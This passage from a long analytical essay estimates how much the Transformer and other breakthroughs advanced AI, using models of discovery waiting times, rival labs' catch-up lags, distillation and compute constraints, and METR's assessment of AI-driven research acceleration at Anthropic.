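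He could also say that language modelling was a small field at the time. He ranked language modelling in 2016 as less competitive than computer vision in 2014, and far less competitive than language modelling in 2021. So by his account, a fairly large jump in 2017 is not that strange.

One objection to Christiano's view is that its predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. Many people were trying to fly before the Wright brothers if balloons and airships count, but few were building powered aeroplanes. Similarly, many people were working on machine translation in 2017, but few were attempting it without recurrence. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, but that most of them were applying existing techniques to new languages or making tiny improvements. If he was right, a count of everyone in the field would greatly overstate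 how many might have found the Transformer.

### A model of the wait

The two views can be put into the same formula. Suppose there are n groups, and each has an arrival rate of r per year. If the groups work independently and their rates stay constant, then

average wait = 1 / (n × r)

chance of still waiting after t years = e^(−n × r × t)

With a rate of 10% per group, the results are:

| Groups | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than two years |
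|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 82% |
| 5 | 2 years | 37% |
| 20 | 6 months | 2% |

On the innovation view, n is small because hardly anyone is trying the idea that will work, and r may be small too. On the industry view, n is large, and a breakthrough consists of several modest steps that different groups can take. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree on the formula and still give estimates of the Transformer's lead time that differ by a factor of twenty.

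The history gives a rough check. About two and three-quarter years passed between attention for translation and the Transformer. If the whole field had been making such discoveries at an average rate of two a year, the chance of waiting that long for one would have been less than 1%. So someone who holds the industry view can't simply count twenty groups from 2014 onwards and conclude that the Transformer was always six months away.

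A combined rate of one discovery every two and three-quarter years would fit that gap best. If that rate were constant, as the model assumes, the expected wait would have been another two and three-quarter years had the Google team done nothing. This is a reasonable argument for a multi-year delay, but the rate was surely rising. If we count from June 2016, when a network based on attention without recurrence first did well, the search took one year, and the same reasoning gives a further wait of about one year.

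One discovery isn't enough to estimate a rate precisely. A wait of one year is statistically compatible with average waits from about three months to forty years. An estimate near one year is preferable because of other developments at the time, especially Facebook's work.

Uncertainty about the rate also makes a long delay more likely than a single best guess suggests. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be six months or four years. The overall average is then two and a quarter years, and there is a 31% chance of waiting more than two years. Averaging the two rates instead would give an expected wait of less than eleven months.

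### Three different histories

If only the 2017 paper is missing, other researchers still have attention, self-attention, Google's 2016 model and Facebook's fast translation system. They need to combine these published ideas and find the engineering details that make the combination work. At a combined rate of one discovery a year, the average delay is one year and the chance of a delay of more than two years is 14%. I estimate a delay of about a year, though two or three years would not be astonishing.

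Suppose instead that nobody had thought of self-attention by 2017. Researchers would have had to discover it and then build a translation system around it. When one step has to come before another, the average waits add up, so two steps that each take a year on average would take two years on average. This scenario is less plausible, because researchers were already applying attention in many ways. They could also have made progress with Facebook's convolutional models in the meantime.

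Without any form of attention, a delay of several years is plausible. This case involves three steps, and if each takes a year on average, the average delay is three years, with about a one in eight chance of more than five. The loss might also be more lasting, because the Nvidia comparison suggests that some tasks are difficult without attention.

But this last scenario requires every group to have missed attention for three years, even though Graves had used something like it in 2013 and DeepMind published its version a month after Bahdanau's. A more realistic scenario removes only Bahdanau's paper. Others would then probably have brought attention to translation around 2015, and the Transformer might have come a year late. Christiano asked the commenter which scenario they meant, and said he might agree about the consequences in some of them but didn't find it very informative to imagine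 an unlikely one.

### When a stall drives away money

The constant rate is the model's weakest assumption, and it conflicts with the commenter's story, in which recurrent networks disappoint, investors leave, fewer groups keep searching, and the next idea takes longer to arrive.

Suppose five groups each have a 10% annual rate of making the discovery, and the number still searching halves every year. The chance of waiting more than two years is then 58%, compared with 37% if every group kept searching. Unless interest revives, there is a 49% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery. With twenty groups at the start, the chances of a wait over two years and of no discovery at all fall to 11% and 6%, because somebody will probably succeed before most of them stop. A stall can therefore sustain itself much more easily in a small field than in a large one.

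I doubt that funding would have fallen so quickly after 2017. Google and Facebook used neural networks for translation, speech and images, and none of these uses depended on building a recurrent GPT-3. Recurrent language models were also still producing new results. In early 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released ELMo, which used LSTMs trained on ordinary text to improve the best scores on six language tasks. Investment in very large language models might well have stopped, as the commenter expected, but the people most likely to find a better design would still have been employed.

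A stall can also make new designs arrive faster. While LSTMs keep improving, researchers can publish by adjusting them, and trying a strange new design is a risky use of time. When the adjustments stop helping, the new design looks more attractive. The net effect depends on whether funders give up before researchers change direction.

A multi-year delay is therefore most plausible if few groups were trying anything like the missing idea, early versions showed little promise, and funding depended on quick success. In 2017, the first condition was partly true and the other two were mostly false.

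### Compute overhang

When a discovery comes late, the progress that follows may be delayed by less. While researchers only have a method that can't use more compute well, chips keep getting cheaper and companies buy more of them for other purposes. This creates a *compute overhang*, a stock of available compute that a better method could use at once.

Suppose labs find a method in year 0, train the first model with one unit of compute, and then use ten times as much each year. They reach some milestone at 10,000 units in year 4. Now suppose they find the method in year 2 instead. By then they have larger clusters, so their first model uses ten units. With the same tenfold growth, they reach 10,000 units in year 5, so the two-year delay in discovery delays the milestone by only one year. If they could start with 100 units in year 2, they would still reach the milestone in year 4.

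There was a large overhang when the Transformer appeared in 2017, because the hardware for a much larger training run already existed. The biggest model in the original paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. GPT-3, three years later, used about 14,000 times as much compute. At the long-run growth rate, training compute would have increased only about a hundredfold in that time. The evidence that the hardware existed in 2017 is that published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute are of the same order as GPT-3's.

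Three years is still a long time to use up compute that was mostly available at the start. Labs had to collect the text, learn to train huge models reliably, and convince themselves that the training was worth paying for. They would still have had to do that work if the Transformer had come late, although they could have done some of it, such as collecting text, while they were still using recurrent models. The overhang would also have been smaller if disappointing language models had led companies to buy fewer chips.

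The commenter used the overhang to argue for the Transformer's importance, because the longer the world went without it, the more compute would have been available when it was discovered. The commenter is right that the eventual jump would have been larger, but the extra compute also means that later milestones would have been delayed less than the discovery itself.

If a discovery came late today, the field would have less room to catch up by spending more. Christiano noted in 2021 that spending a hundred times more is easy when it means $1 million, harder at $100 million, and possible at $10 billion only for the most important tasks. When labs already spend most of what they can afford on training, a new method can use their compute more efficiently, but there is little idle compute left for it to use.

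## What the time rivals take to catch up does and does not show

Nobody can observe how long the field would have been delayed without the Transformer, so any figure for that delay has to be modeled. A catch-up lag can be measured from two dates. An analyst picks a capability, such as a certain score on a test, and counts the days between when an AI model first reached it and when a rival's model did.

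The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. But Moonshot had released the model itself in October, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which gives a lag of 30 to 60 days. The October date is better for judging how quickly Moonshot caught up, but the November date matters to anyone worried about a model that nobody can withdraw.

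### Looking back and looking ahead

The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower reaches that level.

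Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some index and has been gaining a points a year, while the follower gains b points a year. If both keep to a steady pace, then

backward-looking gap = G / a

forward-looking gap = G / b

If a leader gains 14 points a year and a follower 8 points behind gains 10, the leader reached the follower's current score about seven months ago, but the follower will take nearly ten months to reach the leader's current score.

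If the leader then makes a breakthrough worth 7 points overnight, the follower has 15 points to make up instead of 8, and the forward-looking gap grows to 18 months. The backward-looking gap stays at seven months, because the date when the leader passed the follower's present score hasn't changed. A backward-looking gap doesn't reflect a new breakthrough until the follower gets near it, so it can't show that last month's breakthrough was small.

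Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026, shows how a rival's measured lag can differ from the time it needs to match the leading model. From early test results, scaling01 estimated that K3 scored about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Claude Mythos Preview's score of roughly 161 did not affect this figure. scaling01 also extended Moonshot's own trend and forecast that the company would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it. Using the trend for Chinese models as a group gave 11 months.

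Moonshot probably matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. Raschka found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1, which scores above Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. AISI also found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks that models try to break into. Neither result is a score on the index that scaling01 used, so they don't test the forecast directly. But they suggest that Moonshot needed less than seven months, slightly under the bottom of the forecast's 90% interval.

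### GPT-3: two years to a public copy

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper of 28 May 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, on 2 May 2022, but gave the weights only to researchers whose requests it approved. In July, the international project BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. By Epoch AI's dates, outside researchers waited 23 months for the weights of a comparable model, and the general public waited just over 25.

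Other companies had comparable models much earlier but did not release the weights. The Israeli company AI21 Labs began selling access to one in August 2021. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, about a year before describing it in December 2021. The lag behind GPT-3 was therefore about seven months if measured to when DeepMind had a model, over 14 to when customers could use a rival's model, 23 to when approved researchers could get the weights of one, and 25 to when anyone could download them.

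Ben Cottier studied these cases in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the main obstacle for other groups was access to compute, followed by a shortage of people with the necessary engineering skills. This fits the training records. Two years after GPT-3, OPT-175B used 4.3 × 10²³ operations and BLOOM 3.7 × 10²³, both somewhat more than GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Their developers were following a recipe that had been public since 2020, once they had the computers, the people and a reason to do it.

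So the wait of about two years is weak evidence of how far ahead OpenAI's ideas were. DeepMind's seven months are more informative, but they still don't measure the counterfactual delay, because DeepMind trained Gopher after OpenAI had shown that such a large model was worth building.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka also puts R1's lag at 130 days, so R1 had matched o1-preview on the index Raschka uses.

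The lag is longer on other tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines several benchmarks from the period and scores each model relative to the best. R1 was 12.1 points short at first, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. One could also argue for a shorter lag, because DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, only ten weeks after o1-preview.

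DeepSeek could learn a good deal from public information. Cloutier and colleagues point to hints that came before o1. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that search ahead. By mid-2024, they write, every major lab was publishing research on using more compute when answering. OpenAI's announcement of o1 then confirmed that large-scale reinforcement learning worked, and its charts showed accuracy rising steadily as the model trained more and thought longer. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method.

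DeepSeek had to find the method itself, and its method was simpler than the hints suggested. Its researchers gave their base model, DeepSeek-V3, problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. With no worked examples to imitate, the model learned to write longer and better chains of reasoning, and its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The researchers also tried rewarding individual steps, as in the earlier OpenAI paper, but reported that this did not work well for them.

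Part of DeepSeek's method was older than o1. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. With this algorithm, the model generates several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, was released only in late December 2024, less than four weeks before R1. DeepSeek may therefore have spent some of the 130 days finishing a base model good enough to train, which it would have had to do whether or not o1 existed.

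It is less clear whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this. DeepSeek later said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train R1's base model may have included some of those models' answers.

Labs with more chips may have been faster still. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but if it is true, the public lag of several months mostly reflects decisions about what to release.

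### How far behind are rivals now?

For its main comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

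This is a generous rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. The intervals around the two scores overlap widely, so Kimi might count as having caught up. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's central estimate to be higher, it would not have caught up yet.

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models goes back to 2023 and treats two models as level if they score within one point of each other. Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and looked back from a single day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

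Two groups have measured cybersecurity separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
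| Open and closed models, generous rule (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, strict rule (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 6 months on average |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Best open model, overall (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open and closed models, length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 edition | about 4.4 months |
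| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. Between releases, the follower's best score stays the same, so the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. If the first open model to beat it came out 100 days after it did, the lag would average 114 days over that period. Averages over many days, like Epoch AI's, therefore tend to be longer than lags measured on the day of a release.

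The average for Chinese models is high partly because it includes 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model overtook it until May 2024, which is where the 14 months come from. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the table does not show that Chinese models are three months further behind than open ones. In December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count.

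The choice of test can matter more than either of these. On the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 put it about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Agent work and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3 is 95 days. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, the overall figures in the table are probably somewhat too low.

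Open models do not always lag further in hacking than they do overall, even though Barry's figure is longer than Epoch AI's overall average. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. The type of task probably matters as much as the subject. AISI estimated the lag at four months on short exercises and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though it treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

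Finally, a lag in months depends on how fast the frontier has been moving. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's current rate but would have been 16 months at its earlier, slower rate. When the frontier speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

This makes trends in the lag hard to interpret. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have caught up in about half the time in each new era of AI, taking 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the first models built to work as agents. But they chose the benchmarks and the starting model for each era, and there have been only three eras. *How far behind are open models?* found instead that the gap had been smallest around R1's release. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released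 On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted from a chart of closing gaps that open models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same day.

### What copying saves

The lag and the counterfactual delay differ because the follower had help from the leader's success, and because the follower may have faced obstacles that another group would not have. Roughly,

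counterfactual delay = lag + time saved by copying − time lost to obstacles

A follower's first advantage is knowing that the breakthrough is possible. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a contest in November 2020 by a wide margin, but DeepMind didn't publish the details until the following July. By then a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing little more than the outline of the design. Epoch AI calls this pretty close to a reproduction. On one measure of accuracy from the contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, though the academics used perhaps half as much compute. The seven-month lag is how long a capable team needed when it had an outline and proof that the design would work. Without that proof, the team might have spent those months on something else.

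A published paper saves rivals more time, since it rules out the approaches that failed. So does hiring someone who has seen the method working. Epoch AI points out that leading labs also read their rivals' papers and hire their staff. That limits how much copying can narrow the gap between two labs, but it doesn't make the lag a better estimate of how long a rival would have taken alone.

Rivals can also copy a leading language model by training on its outputs, which people loosely call *distillation*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had over 10 million exchanges with the model. At 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models.

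Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. If the saving is threefold, it equals a year of better methods at the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014–2023, or about five months at the 14-fold yearly growth from methods and compute together. At the second rate, a lab that is four months behind with distillation might be nine months behind without it, before allowing for anything it learned from papers or the leader's former employees.

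### What holds rivals back

Followers often lack chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, which doubts that copying can fully make up for a tenfold difference. A lab with so much less compute may understand a new method within weeks but still take months to use it at full scale. Without the leader, the discovery would more likely have come from another rich lab than from one short of chips, so the time a follower loses to a chip shortage should not count towards the estimate of how much longer the field would have waited.

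Richer rivals can catch up very quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index by 23 October 2026, less than eight weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Over the same months, the lag between open and closed models was several times as long in some fields. Anyone using catch-up times to judge how hard a breakthrough was to find should use the fastest rival's time.

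Other followers do not try, or try late. GPT-3 had no fully public copy for over two years, partly because few organisations wanted to spend millions of dollars repeating someone else's experiment and then give away the result. A company may also match a leading model without releasing its own. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since 2024, so its progress appears late or not at all in the record of open models. Leaders also delay releases, which shortens the apparent lag. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before the public saw it.

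### A longer lag without a breakthrough

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may soon provide a test. Chinese labs had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, so they did not need to import them. Such chips now need a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

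The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The longer wait alone would increase its lag. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, each three months behind the frontier on arrival, its lag averages six months and peaks at nine. With a year between releases and the same lag on arrival, it averages nine months and peaks at 15. Other Chinese labs might reduce the effect by releasing something better in between, but they would be short of chips too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

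If the Chinese lag doubles in 2027, the cause could be an American breakthrough that is unusually hard to copy, or it could be a shortage of chips. Comparing the Chinese labs with rivals that still have chips can help distinguish the two. If Google and OpenAI keep matching Anthropic within weeks while Moonshot falls further behind, hardware is the likely cause. If all three fall behind, a breakthrough becomes a much better explanation. However, American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which would slow the Chinese labs more than Google, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chip rule from the effect of less distillation.

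### From a gap of months to a claim of years

A rival that catches up in four months was not years behind on that capability, but it might still have been years behind if the leader had never shown the way. Anyone who claims that DeepSeek would otherwise have been two years behind o1 has to argue that copying saved it about 20 months, since the observed lag was four months.

A two-year delay is hard to believe in this case. DeepSeek already had its algorithm, several labs were publishing related work, and Google released a reasoning model three months after o1-preview. OpenAI mainly gave these labs the confidence to spend much more on reinforcement learning. A delay of six months to a year is easier to defend, although it is still a guess.

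Very short lags are the most informative. In Epoch AI's illustration, a full training run takes around three months, and a lab also needs time to plan one. So a rival that matches a new model in eight weeks probably started before it saw the result, unless it only had to train an existing model further. Google's match of Fable 5.1 looks like parallel work, which makes it very unlikely that the field would otherwise have waited years for that level of performance.

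A rival's lag of six months to a year is consistent with almost any estimate of how much later the breakthrough would have come without the leader. The rival may have been nearly finished but short of chips, or it may have had no idea where to begin until it read the leader's paper. To tell which, we need to know what the rival had published, what it was training and whom it had hired before the leader's announcement.

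Before treating a two-year lag like OPT-175B's as strong evidence that a breakthrough put the field years ahead, one has to ask which rivals were trying to match it. Meta shared OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, with researchers 23 months after OpenAI's paper, but by then DeepMind had had a larger model for well over a year.

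## Does a lead last, and does it move the whole field?

GPT-3 put OpenAI only about seven months ahead of DeepMind, but it may have moved both companies forward. The field can keep the full gain from a breakthrough even after the lab that made it loses its lead. Whether later milestones also arrive sooner depends on how fast the field progresses after the breakthrough.

### Two models of progress

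In the *trend model*, capability depends mainly on the date. Progress follows a trend set by cheaper chips, growing budgets and more people entering the field, and individual advances land above or below it by chance. After a jump worth a year of progress, the next advances are small or late until the trend catches up, so milestones more than about a year away arrive when they would have without the jump.

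In the *cumulative model*, advances come at random times, and each improves on the best existing system by a random amount. Progress after a jump continues from the new level instead of returning to an earlier trend line, so a jump worth a year of progress brings every later milestone forward by a year.

The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 fits the trend model, since nobody launched a longer ship until 1899. The superconductor of 1987 fits neither model, because the record rose faster after the jump than before it.

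Many cases probably lie between the two models, with part of the lead surviving. If φ is the share that survives each year, then

lead after t years = initial lead × φᵗ

The cumulative model corresponds to a φ of 1, and the trend model to a φ close to 0. If φ is 0.5, a 12-month lead shrinks to six months after one year and to three after two.

A lead is likely to shrink somewhat even if advances build on one another. Researchers may be drawing on a limited stock of ideas. If so, when a lab finds a big idea early, progress slows a little after the jump because the field has already used an idea it would otherwise have found later.

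### What data would tell them apart

With a long record that contains several jumps, a researcher could make three comparisons:

- **Growth after a large advance.** It should be slower than usual in the trend model and normal in the cumulative model.
- **The effect of waiting.** In the trend model, a long pause makes the next advance larger, because the line has kept rising. In the cumulative model, the length of the pause makes no difference.
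- **The spread of long-run gains.** In the trend model, good and bad luck cancel out, so gains over ten years vary no more than gains over one. In the cumulative model, luck adds up. The variance is ten times as large over ten years, and a typical deviation is about three times as large.

AI Impacts made a rough test of this, using advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which favours the cumulative model. But the work was preliminary and unpublished, the data were probably incomplete, and the researchers did no rigorous statistics. The technologies they studied were also still growing roughly exponentially, and a technology close to its limits might behave differently.

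AI's own record is too short for a good test. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in its capabilities index in April 2026, its data went back only to March 2022, a period long enough to measure four separate one-year gains but no ten-year gain.

Both models also assume that a jump doesn't change the research process. That is reasonable for steamships, but a better AI model can help its developers build the next one. If it helps enough, the lead will grow by itself.

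### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited the evaluation group to examine its internal data, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's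 systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's variant of the capabilities index. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. A year at that speed contains 22.8 months of progress at the old rate, so Anthropic ended the year 10.8 months ahead of its own earlier trend. The other estimates give very different leads:

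| Estimate | Speed relative to the old rate | Lead gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.9 | 10.8 months |
| 95% interval, low end | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 95% interval, high end | 2.8 | 21.6 months |
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.2 months |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 22.8 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 4.8 months |

METR settled on about twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure of 1.4 may not reflect the acceleration of the whole field, because METR's two possible explanations for it both concern how Anthropic's models score. Those models' earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

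METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the current speed is 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also derive 1.7 from METR's report. The 80% estimate applies only to the recent pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so it would be wrong to credit AI with 80% of the whole year's lead.

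Readers cannot check the 80% figure. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even the people who saw this evidence were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. That is a reasonable motive, and it also suggests that Anthropic expects its lead to shrink if rivals learn these details.

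METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. A more basic problem is that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are now too easy for its best models. Scores on well-specified tasks may also be a poor measure of progress on messier work.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

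Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each contributes half, and compute keeps growing at the old rate. To double total progress, better methods must contribute three times as much as before, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, then

speed of finding methods = √(researcher speed × experimental compute)

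where each quantity is relative to its earlier value. Tripling the speed of finding methods with the same experimental compute requires researchers to work 3² = 9 times as fast.

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires a speedup of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as fast. The two figures roughly agree, which is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much their tools help them, and both figures could be wrong by a lot.

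Evidence from earlier in 2026 pointed to a smaller effect. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagreed. In Cotra's simplest calculation, researchers who work twice as fast find methods 1.4 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

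The figure of 1.7 surprised many forecasters. In the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised by their reaction. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for a previous model had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

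### One jump or a faster rate at Anthropic?

The Mythos Preview jump could explain some or all of the acceleration that METR measured, because a single jump raises the average growth rate of any period that includes it. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could fit one jump followed by a return to the old rate. But he thinks the unreleased models that METR added to the chart rule this out, because their scores kept rising too quickly for that.

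It is still possible that there was both a jump and a faster slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with help from an AI model and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the data quite well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the start of the faster slope ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. These are one commenter's fits to a few points with wide error bars, but they show that METR's figure of 1.9 may include some of the jump.

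The choice matters more as time passes. Suppose the jump was worth five months and happened in April 2026. Anthropic's lead over its own old trend would then be:

| Interpretation | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old rate | 5 months | 5 months |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 9 months | 16 months |
| No jump, but 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 11 months | 22 months |

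In October 2026 the largest estimate is about twice the smallest. A year later it would be more than four times the smallest, so another year of scores should help settle the question.

Even a lasting change in the rate of progress may not come from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a similar change, but not until late 2025. The frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it did originally, as it would be if AI assistance had doubled the speed of progress on top of the earlier doubling. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

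This is a serious alternative, and some of METR's findings are compatible with it. METR suspects other causes in late 2025. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one preferred an explanation given only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it, which is close to how Cotra reads METR's conclusion.

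If a late change in training methods explains the acceleration, Anthropic's rate should stay near its present level in 2027, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance explains it, the rate should keep rising that year as the models improve, and it should also rise at other labs with equally good internal models.

### What exclusive use of a model is worth

Companies use their models internally before they release them. Suppose a lab has a model that makes its overall progress s times as fast, and that it uses the model for m months before rivals have anything comparable. It makes s × m months of progress while its rivals make m, so

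lead gained = (s − 1) × m

At a speed-up of 1.7, three months of exclusive use adds 2.1 months to the lead. To add two years to its lead in six months, a lab would need a speed-up of five, because (5 − 1) × 6 = 24. At 1.7, that gain would take almost three years of exclusive use. Even at 2.8, the top of METR's interval, it would take more than 13 months.

The s in this formula has to be the speed-up in overall progress. Using the tenfold speed-up of researchers instead would make three months of exclusive use appear to be worth 27 months.

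Rivals usually have good models of their own, which reduces the gain. If their models make them r times as fast, the lead grows by (s − r) × m. If s is 1.7 and r is 1.5, three months of exclusive use adds less than three weeks to the lead.

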